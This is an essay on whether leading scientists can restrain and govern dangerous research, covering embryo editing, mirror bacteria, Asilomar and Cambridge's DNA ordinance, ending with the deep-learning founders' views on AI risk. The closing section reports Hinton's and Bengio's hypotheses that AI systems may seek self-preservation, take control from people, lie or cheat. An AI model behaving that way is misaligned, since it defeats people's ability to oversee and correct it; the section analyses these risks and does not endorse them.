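In March 2015 *Don't edit the human germ line*, by Edward Lanphier and colleagues, urged scientists not to modify human embryos and suggested a voluntary moratorium. A week later *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification* took a narrower position. It strongly discouraged using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but supported continued research. Its 18 authors included Doudna, as well as Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. That December an international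 summit chaired by Baltimore said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

The position softened in early 2017, when a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which the committee admitted were vague.

In November 2018, news broke that twin girls had been born from embryos that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Jon Cohen (2019) reported in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* that Ryan Ferrell, who handled He Jiankui's publicity, had listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected beforehand.

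Some of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan were well established. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write the 2017 report, heard in January 2018 that an ethics panel had approved the plan. Porteus spent at least half an hour angrily telling He Jiankui why it was wrong, and then assumed that the argument had worked. The trial had begun months earlier. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, also objected, but stayed in touch in the hope of slowing He Jiankui down.

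Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, advised against the experiment and later urged him to get proper ethical approval. When Quake heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" The Nobel laureate Craig Mello responded to the same news by saying that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asking not to be kept informed. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) used his emails to show that he nevertheless remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company.

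None of these four made the plan public. Greely (2019), a law professor and one of the 18 authors in 2015, named seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge and said nothing. Each had said he tried to discourage the experiment.

Porteus gave the fullest explanation. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), he said that he could perhaps have asked a senior colleague for advice without breaking the confidence. But he doubted Baltimore's view that anyone who hears of such a plan should tell someone, because he thought scientists need to trust one another to keep confidences. According to GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis*, he later wished he had alerted other experts.

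Hurlbut said that people were in unfamiliar territory and had not been sure what to do. Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist, was in the room when the first couples discussed consent, but said he had been chatting about something else and that the matter was none of his business. Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) that keeping quiet did not seem like "a scientist taking responsibility".

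### How a close network protected a breach

Closure should have made this breach easy to discover, since many of the confidants knew one another. Porteus, Hurlbut and Quake all worked at Stanford, and several others advised the same company. If each of 60 people had independently passed on the news with probability 0.2, as in the earlier example, the chance that all stayed silent would have been 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1 in 650,000. Even a 50 percent chance of secrecy would have required each person's probability of speaking out to be only about 1 percent.

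The figure of 60 includes people who only suspected, or who learned late. Still, it suggests that a breach is not much more likely to be exposed when more people know about it, if they were all told in confidence. The trust that led He Jiankui to tell them also made them reluctant to tell anyone else. Some also had business ties to him. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, had approached investors about a company to offer embryo editing to medical tourists.

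The news did not reach people who might have acted on it. Doudna had known He Jiankui for two years and had invited him to a meeting that Porteus also attended, but she learned of the babies only when he emailed her that week about the birth. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, broke the story after finding descriptions of the project in a Chinese clinical trial registry.

Private disapproval reached He Jiankui but did not stop him. He had public funding and companies in China, and he expected the experiment to win a Nobel Prize. The goodwill of a few American scientists mattered little to him by comparison. He also used his acquaintance with them to look respectable, thanking Hurlbut on a slide at a CRISPR conference.

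Punishment came quickly once the story was public. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling the research "crazy", and Baltimore criticized it at a second summit, in Hong Kong. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison and gave two colleagues lesser sentences. The confidants fared much better. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Porteus, Hurlbut and Quake and cleared all three without releasing details. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate and attended the consent meeting with Yu.

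Scientists then disagreed about whether a firmer rule would have helped. The organizers of the Hong Kong summit declined to call for a ban. In March 2019 Berg and 17 others, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. They proposed that countries forbid pregnancies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then each decide whether to allow any. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. Neither Doudna nor Baltimore signed, so the leading figures who had agreed in 2015 were now divided.

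Alta Charo, a bioethicist on the 2017 committee, asked whether anyone could believe that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. It probably would not have, but it might have changed what his confidants did. The 2017 criteria were vague enough that He Jiankui could tell Charo he had met them all, and anyone who heard his plans had to judge whether that was true. Under a flat prohibition, they would have known that his plans broke the rules.

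Work on embryos has continued. In June 2026, Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

### Mirror bacteria

The building blocks of proteins and DNA can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life makes proteins mainly from left-handed units and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Most experts think nobody will be able to make one for another 10 to 30 years.

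In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and they identified mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled that "everybody" thought the idea was cool (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. That year the foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota.

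The warning came from outside this group. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, paid Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including this one. Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists he knew, then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and a group that included Adamala to look for a flaw in the argument. In early 2024 Relman and a colleague visited Glass, who at first thought the danger couldn't be real but said that "the more this went on, the more I started feeling ill."

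Worry about mirror bacteria spread from person to person, as worry about recombinant DNA had in the 1970s, but it also had to cross between fields. Chemists who made mirror molecules did not know how close biologists were to building artificial cells, and neither group had closely examined how immune systems would respond. A dense network within one field might have kept missing the problem, because its members mostly knew the same things.

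In December 2024 Adamala, Glass, Relman, Szostak and 34 others published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They argued that mirror bacteria might evade the defenses of people, animals and plants and do irreversible harm. They wanted a ban on research aimed at creating such bacteria and asked funders not to support it. They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs. The group acknowledged that some of its members had themselves held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Like Berg in 1974, these members had already given up what they were asking others to forgo.

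By April 2025, according to Zadeh, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent mirror life. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June, where many felt that self-regulation would not be enough. Adamala said that almost everyone in the small community that had wanted to build mirror cells had agreed not to. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for such work, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

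Some critics doubt the danger, and others fear a wider ban. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly against natural organisms in a world full of food that doesn't suit them. He ranked them at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Alexander Titus, who sits on a US commission on biotechnology, thinks mirror bacteria distract from existing dangers.

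Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has a more direct stake, because his laboratory has spent a decade working toward a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu says it could produce useful drugs and that a living mirror organism remains far beyond present science. Glass thinks a mirror ribosome would shorten the 10 to 30 years considerably, and Adamala thinks research should stop short of building one.

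In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop on these questions. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record no consensus. One participant thought it was too early to settle on ways to reduce the risk. Others asked for clear technical milestones at which scientists would stop and weigh the evidence. Ellington had doubts about the danger but suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

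Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror* that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium by February 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, found this disappointing because he thought a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life should be uncontroversial. He also wanted experiments on whether immune systems would really fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which researchers could do without making the bacteria.

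In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board asked scientists to define red lines well before mirror life became feasible. According to United Nations University's summary, *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, the board's brief rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. Ireland, writing in July in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, still knew of no group trying to create a mirror organism. In November Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, which could help expose a breach, but only after it had happened.

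### Few hands or many

| Case | Groups able to do it | Ties among them | What they gave up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | A few, including the two that had done it | Close; some signers shared an institution | About a year of new experiments | No known breach in a year |
| Embryo editing | Many, wherever CRISPR skills and a fertility clinic came together | Leaders met often, and He Jiankui knew several | The chance of a medical first | Twins born in 2018 |
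| Mirror bacteria | None yet | A small community, with new ties across fields | A distant goal and, for some, a line of funded work | No known attempt |

The number of people able to do the forbidden experiment fits the outcomes better than ties to leading scientists, since He Jiankui had plenty of those ties. Suppose each capable group has a 99 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is 95 percent with five groups (0.99⁵) but about 5 percent with 300. A pause can therefore hold in a large field if the experiment needs rare equipment, and may fail in a smaller one if the experiment is cheap.

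The bird flu and embryo cases differed in other ways. Flu researchers had already published their main result and were waiting for permission to continue, while the first person to edit a baby could still hope for fame. The US government was watching the flu laboratories closely, whereas He Jiankui worked under arguably unclear regulations.

Mirror bacteria are not yet a real test of restraint, because the organism may be decades away and researchers who abandon it now give up little chance of being first. Lentzos wants funders and journals to enforce the rules, though this would have less effect on a company or government program that does not need to publish.

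The harder decision may first arise over the mirror ribosome, which would have medical uses. Zhu's laboratory said in 2025 that it was still years away. The UN board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might try.

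## Whether leading scientists may govern their own dangerous research

Whoever decides whether anyone may build a mirror ribosome will also decide how much risk everyone else must accept. Eleven biologists made this kind of decision for their whole field in 1974, and 39 flu researchers did so for theirs in 2012. Even if their networks explain how they agreed, that doesn't settle whether they had the right to decide.

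### The case for self-government

The chemist Michael Polanyi gave a classic defense of scientific self-government in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asked how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest. If each took a share of the pieces and worked alone, few pieces in any share would fit together. They would do better working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone placed a piece, the rest could look for the next step. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate this way by reading one another's results, and that a central authority would make the group only as effective as the person in charge.

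Polanyi also argued that scientists can judge research collectively. Each understands only a tiny part of science but can judge work in some neighboring fields, and these areas overlap to cover all of science. Authority is therefore "established between scientists, not above them", though he admitted that distinguished scientists have more of it than junior ones. He thought the general public could not take part in the setting where scientists make discoveries.

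Polanyi's argument is better support for letting scientists judge the merit of research than for letting them judge its dangers. He recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio about technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb provided one within months. He concluded that nobody can steer science toward useful ends, but the story equally suggests that scientists may fail to foresee harmful ones. In his analogy, scientists are puzzle solvers who need to see every piece, so his argument favors publishing results over withholding them. It also leaves out industrial and government laboratories, where much dangerous work takes place.

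Paul Berg defended scientists' self-government in an essay on the 1975 Asilomar conference, pointing out that scientists had sounded the alarm about recombinant DNA before politicians, religious groups or journalists did. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, added that scientists' openness and caution had helped to avoid restrictive national legislation. The guidelines could therefore start out strict and loosen as evidence accumulated. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and millions of them had caused no documented harm to public health. This is good evidence for flexible rules, but it cannot show that the scientists were entitled to take the risk, because nobody knew in 1975 how the experiments would turn out.

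The law professor Roger Dworkin, who spoke at Asilomar, agreed that scientists can act early. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), he wrote that legal institutions learn of scientific developments only after they have happened, and that he could hardly imagine a policy meeting happening sooner than Asilomar. But he still thought it came too late. The technique already existed and had caused great excitement, so nobody at the meeting asked whether scientists should do the research at all.

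Dworkin also offered an explanation for why scientists might obey rules they made themselves. He compared the conference to a town meeting in colonial New England. The participants shared rooms, ate together and rarely left the grounds for three days. The organizers proposed a statement, and the others ratified it. He thought the resulting solidarity and mutual respect made the statement "morally binding" on everyone who took part.

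But outside law also influenced the rules. The scientists reacted most strongly when Dworkin told them they might be liable if their work injured anyone, an elementary point to a lawyer. The next day, several of the people drafting the statement told him the legal talks had a major effect on it. Fear of the courts may explain some of the caution that looks like self-government.

### What the organizers left off the agenda

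The historian Susan Wright, who traced the rise and fall of genetic engineering controls in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), sees the conference as "an inherently political event". In an email quoted by Biosafety Now, a group she belongs to, she argues that the NIH had already decided to develop voluntary safety controls and that the organizers designed the meeting to support this decision. They therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions, about future military, industrial and medical uses. Voluntary rules from a research funder could do little about such uses, while the biologists could present laboratory containment as their own problem.

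Sheldon Krimsky made a related criticism of the NIH guidelines that followed. In comments printed in *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), he wrote that the guidelines mainly addressed the short-term risk of spreading organisms, and that many assurances of safety relied on analogy and assumption instead of hard data. He also thought academic science had become an industry in which researchers competed for scarce federal money.

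Dworkin's observations at Asilomar support much of this. For three days the chairs ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order. Three lawyers then got 20 minutes each on the last evening. Yet speakers kept repeating that avoiding outside control was crucial.

Berg and Singer replied that the narrow agenda was deliberate. There was little time, and they thought it premature to discuss uses that were speculative and far off. This is a fair reason for leaving out the alteration of human genes, which nobody could do then, but a weaker one for leaving out commerce, because Stanford had applied for its patent three months before the meeting.

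It is also weak on weapons. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret bioweapons program, and Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Although they would hardly have admitted this, discussing weapons would have made it harder to treat laboratory accidents as the main danger.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

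Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and its place in society, object to more than the choice of topics in 1975. In Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, they argue that self-regulation lets scientists decide which risks the public may debate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading scientists call for restraint, and people admire them for it.
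2. The scientists define the problem as the hazards they know best.
3. Everyone else then has to defer to them, because only technical questions remain.
4. People who raise other questions appear not to understand the science.
5. Society loses the chance to decide which kinds of progress it wants.

Jasanoff and colleagues' main example is genetically modified crops. The Asilomar scientists did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt they could not reliably assess the risks. When companies later sold such crops, people fought over biodiversity, patents and food supplies. Opponents boycotted them and destroyed test plots, and governments took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff and colleagues see this as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed.

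The order of events fits their argument, but the conflict might have happened anyway. Opposition was especially strong outside the United States, where people also had reasons to resent American exports and large seed companies. A meeting in 1975 also could not have settled much about crops that did not yet exist.

The two sides also disagree about whether self-regulation earns public trust. In a 2004 article quoted by the biology blog Sandwalk (2007), Berg wrote that "we gained the public's trust". The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* likewise says scientists earned it by stepping back from exciting experiments. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues instead that self-regulation may win acquiescence and autonomy for a while but has led to "reactive distrust".

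Events soon after the conference give Berg's version little support. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Under threat of legislation, the NIH added a few public members to its advisory committee. According to Distillations magazine, Berg told a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". This does not prove Hurlbut right about the long run, because neither he nor Berg offers a measure of how much people trusted scientists before and after the conference.

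### Who was absent, and who stood to gain

Cobb describes the 1975 participants as almost all white, with few women and nobody from China or the Global South. Dworkin counts about 35 scientists for every policy expert. One of the four lawyers was married to an organizer. Dworkin mentions no laboratory technicians, who would have been among the first people infected by anything that escaped.

The argument from exclusion is that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it, and that outsiders notice different dangers than leading scientists do. The first point applies to residents of a town next to a laboratory, even if they know no biology. The second applies more to people excluded because of their rank or discipline, since a technician may know how often people break the rules, and an ecologist may ask what happens outside the laboratory.

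One group of critics, from the left-wing scientists' organization Science for the People, chose not to attend and sent an open letter calling for direct public involvement. Dworkin thought this was a sensible tactic, because if they had attended and lost the vote, they would have lent the result their moral authority. By staying away, they could go on attacking it.

Conflicts of interest were a further problem. According to Park and Thacher, most members of the panel the NIH chose to write its guidelines were scientists who already used recombinant DNA or planned to. Dworkin defended the organizers of Asilomar, who had stopped their own experiments and let reporters watch, and doubted that any of them had gained by it. But he thought scientists who regulate scientists will always look like "foxes sent to guard the chicken coop". They cannot disprove the charge even when it is false, which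 makes their rules less persuasive to everyone else.

### How Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided for itself

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the third of four levels of containment. Barbara Ackerman, a city councillor who already knew of the plan, attended the university's low-key meeting about it, and a local newspaper put the story on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines.

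Residents packed City Hall. One protest sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records Vellucci telling the Harvard scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", by which he meant abbreviations that most people in the room did not understand. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

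The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. Sullivan (1976) wrote to the council that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and some neutral members because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists because he would struggle to find any who had not already made up their minds, and critics were already complaining that scientists with an interest in the experiments controlled them.

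Sullivan instead chose Cambridge residents with no stake in the research. They included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor, a nun who worked with a local hospital, an infectious disease physician, and Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University. The health commissioner was the first chairman, but he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans, and question the universities' safety committees.

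The board's members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge city council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* by 9 votes to 0. It required laboratories to test modified organisms for antibiotic resistance, to check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and to report unusual illnesses. Every institution's safety committee had to include a member from the community, and a new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Vellucci had proposed a complete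 ban. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when that proposal failed, Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

Cambridge's experience weakens the case that only scientists can make sensible rules. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the city's board in The Harvard Crimson. The objection that public rulemaking is too slow is not strong either. The city went from its first hearing to a law in under eight months, about as long as the time between the Berg letter and the end of Asilomar, although the board had finished federal guidelines to work from. The ordinance also covered every laboratory in the city, including those of companies outside the NIH's authority. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council revived the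 board in 1980 to study commercial manufacture.

The case has limits as a model. Ackerman warned that if scientists could not do the work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town where the ordinance had no force. Park and Thacher, who wanted the board to go further, thought it succeeded partly because scientists in Cambridge disagreed openly, so laypeople could hear experts challenge one another. Laypeople can also end up with as narrow an agenda as scientists do. Sullivan had asked the board only whether the research might harm public health, and the board acknowledged in its report that the larger ethical questions lay beyond this.

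### When the subject is itself a secret

The Cambridge board could work in public because the method for recombining DNA was already public. In 1940, a citizens' panel could not have judged Fermi's measurement of carbon without learning the result. If each of nine members had an independent 2 percent chance of accidentally revealing it, the chance of a leak would have been 17 percent (1 − 0.98⁹).

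One way around this is to let the public decide what kinds of results scientists should withhold, who should review them and how long they may stay secret. A small group that included some laypeople could then apply those rules to individual cases and publish its decisions once the danger had passed. Gregory Breit's subcommittee of 1940 promised eventual publication, but the public had no part in setting its terms.

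Public debate works only if people can describe the danger in general terms without giving it away. Biologists can debate mirror bacteria openly because nobody knows how to make them. A public debate in 1940 about whether to hide measurements of carbon would have shown German physicists where to look. In such cases critics of self-governance have no complete answer, and the best available check may be a review after the event.

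### What a wider meeting produced in 2025

The organizers of the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar tried to address many of the old complaints. More than 300 people attended in February 2025, including artists, social scientists, Indigenous participants and 60 young "next-generation leaders", according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. They discussed bioweapons, artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and public involvement.

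The participants in the 2025 meeting published 27 "entreaties" instead of voting on a single statement. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10 percent of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of language to contrast these documents with the 1975 statement. The earlier scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty is a request for somebody else to act, so its signers promised nothing that a regulator could enforce.

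That contrast does not prove that wide participation prevents commitment, because the meetings also differed in other ways. The 1975 meeting had one urgent question, a pause that had to end, and an agency waiting for advice, and the 2025 meeting had none of these. Cobb, who attended in 2025, sees the entreaties as a start and thinks the most specific ones could help people who want to regulate the technology.

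Inviting a wider range of people also did not guarantee a broader debate. Cobb reports that participants did not discuss embryo editing, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population) or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organizers had explicitly raised the last topic. Another participant complained in GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, that nobody asked why the public had lost trust.

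### The same complaint about AI safety

The most detailed of the 27 entreaties was about artificial intelligence in biotechnology. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organize the meeting, told Rice University that people hearing about the Cambridge dispute may well think of AI, because societies weigh new technologies in familiar ways.

Some researchers make a complaint about AI safety that resembles Jasanoff's. Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that several overlapping communities had merged into one. These communities shared an interest in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, and in threats to humanity's survival. In their account, members sustain the community through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and spread their view of which dangers matter most as they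 take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations. This complaint concerns people's convictions more than their profits, unlike the charge that AI companies want rules that suit their business.

A defender can reply that much of this discussion takes place on public forums, which makes it more open than most invisible colleges. A close community may also be right about a danger that others have missed. But public forums do not fully resolve the complaint, because an outsider can read every post and still have no influence over which projects get money or which risks companies test for.

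### Designs that combine a small group with wider consent

Exclusivity probably helps enforcement, since people find it harder to break a promise they made face to face, and a small group can agree on something definite. But it harms legitimacy, because the people who made the promise chose one another, and those left out have no reason to feel bound by it.

Cambridge's ordinance let scientists keep running their institutions' safety committees, where they could recognize a badly designed experiment, but each committee had a member from outside. Elected councillors set the rules and the penalties. A community member might hesitate to challenge a room full of experts, so the city's own committee and its power to inspect mattered.

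Jasanoff and colleagues favor another approach, proposed by the National Research Council in 1996, in which experts and the public repeatedly reconsider both the risks and how they first framed them. This partly resembles Berg and Singer's case for guidelines that change with the evidence, but it would let the public change the questions as well as the safety rules. The public could also refuse a technology outright. In 2011, for example, 11 members of Germany's national ethics council advised against ever permitting genetic testing of embryos before implantation.

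In *A Reset for Bioethics*, Hunt, Kysar and colleagues argue that international deliberation on genome editing should stop putting science and technology first, address a wider range of questions, and reconsider who benefits and who bears the risks. Matthew Porteus, a co-author, had kept He Jiankui's plan private in 2018.

Such designs need an institution that will keep them running. In 2019 the NIH replaced its recombinant DNA committee with a panel of scientists, clinicians and patient advocates. The panel later spent two years planning how to involve communities in research. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the agency's director praised the plan at the meeting where the panel presented it, and the members learned that the meeting would be their last.

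## How the founders of deep learning came to disagree about catastrophic risk

The technology behind today's AI models also came from a small group of people who knew one another well. The models are neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Researchers train them by showing them examples and adjusting the connections until their answers improve. Training networks with many layers of units is called deep learning. Around 2000, few computer scientists expected much of it. Three who did, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

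### The group that kept neural networks alive

LeCun was a graduate student in Paris when he met Hinton in 1985, and two years later he joined Hinton's laboratory in Toronto. He then moved to Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where he built networks that could read handwritten digits. Bengio worked there briefly in the early 1990s before taking a post in Montreal. In 1998 he, LeCun and others published a widely cited paper on reading documents by machine.

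In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which pays for scientists at different universities to meet and work together, began funding a program on neural computation led by Hinton. LeCun and Bengio joined, along with other computer scientists and some neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. The members met regularly and discussed unfinished work. These meetings mattered to them because reviewers at the main conferences often rejected papers on neural networks.

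The program had official funding, but nobody in it could tell the others what to work on. In practice it was an invisible college with a budget. Each of the three founders had ties to the other two, and the people they trained added more:

| Researcher | Doctorate with | Later worked with | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Hinton | | Google, OpenAI |
| Ian Goodfellow | Bengio | | Google, OpenAI, Apple |
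| Koray Kavukcuoglu | LeCun | | DeepMind |
| Marc'Aurelio Ranzato | LeCun | Hinton | Google, Facebook |
| Hugo Larochelle | Bengio | Hinton | Twitter, Google |

If we count only these ties and the three among the founders, the eight people have 10 of 28 possible ties, a density of 0.36. This figure doesn't apply to the whole field, because the table lists only people who had such ties. But through these ties Hinton, for example, could hear about LeCun's laboratory from Ranzato as well as from LeCun.

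However, the group had formed to spread an idea. Its members wanted other people to read their papers and try their methods, and they had no reason to hold anything back. Their friendship helped them through years of neglect, but that is poor evidence that it could have supported restraint.

In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin using a deep network. Google bought their small company the next year. LeCun started an AI laboratory at Facebook, now Meta, in late 2013. Bengio stayed at his university, though many of his students went to companies.

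The field soon became far too large for the old network. In 2023, 2,778 people answered a survey of AI researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If each kept up with 20 of the others, the density of their network would be about 0.7 percent. Two respondents chosen at random would share only about 0.14 contacts on average, compared with 1.3 in a field of 300. Some subgroups must be much denser. But the founders now influence most of the field through their fame and former students, and very few researchers have a personal tie to a founder that they could lose.

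### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He had come to suspect that digital networks might be a better form of intelligence than brains. Thousands of copies of one network can each learn something different and then share it by copying their connection strengths, while people have to explain things to each other in words. He also no longer believed, as he long had, that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away.

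In Toronto in November 2026, Hinton admitted that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than humans. He now doubts this because, he said, "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things" (Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He compared humans supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

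Hinton's main argument concerns subgoals, the intermediate steps that an AI system works out for itself. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) retells an example in which someone asks a system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted the reduction for their own benefit. Hinton still worries that even a well-meaning system might take control away from people to get things done.

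Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 percent risk of human extinction from AI within decades. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). In 1939, Isidor Rabi gave Fermi much the same answer about a 10 percent chance.

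Huang is right that nobody can measure such a probability, but that does not make it small. The bus comparison, however, leaves out what passengers lose by staying at home. Hinton himself expects AI to bring immense benefits in medicine. Someone could accept his figure and still want to continue developing AI, particularly if they thought engineers could make it safer along the way.

### Bengio's reports, his laboratory and his letter

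Bengio has described his own change of mind more harshly. In an October 2026 open letter to the researchers he had trained, he wrote that he used to play down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he called "motivated reasoning" (Bengio, 2026). This ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and he saw that the field was much further along than he had assumed.

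In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Neither Hinton nor LeCun signed, and no leading company announced a pause. Two months later Hinton and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

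Bengio then tried to find out what other experts could agree on by chairing the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. It summarized the evidence without recommending policies and acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

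In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to build AI systems that are safe by design. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and in 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed another 300 million Canadian dollars. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants guardrails for AI similar to nuclear arms controls.

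Bengio's technical argument goes further than Hinton's in explaining where unwanted goals come from. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he sets out roughly these steps:

1. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. People wrote that text in pursuit of goals, so the model picks up patterns of behavior that serve goals.
2. They then train it by trial and error, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward.
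3. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so training can favor them although nobody asked for them.
4. A larger model with more training is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including ones that its developers did not foresee.

He offers these as hypotheses. He says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for how the systems behave and imply nothing about consciousness. If he is right, such behavior could become more serious as models improve, unless developers train them differently. The last step is the most open to challenge, because a better model may also understand more accurately what people want, as Hinton's own carbon dioxide example suggests.

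### LeCun's case against the alarm

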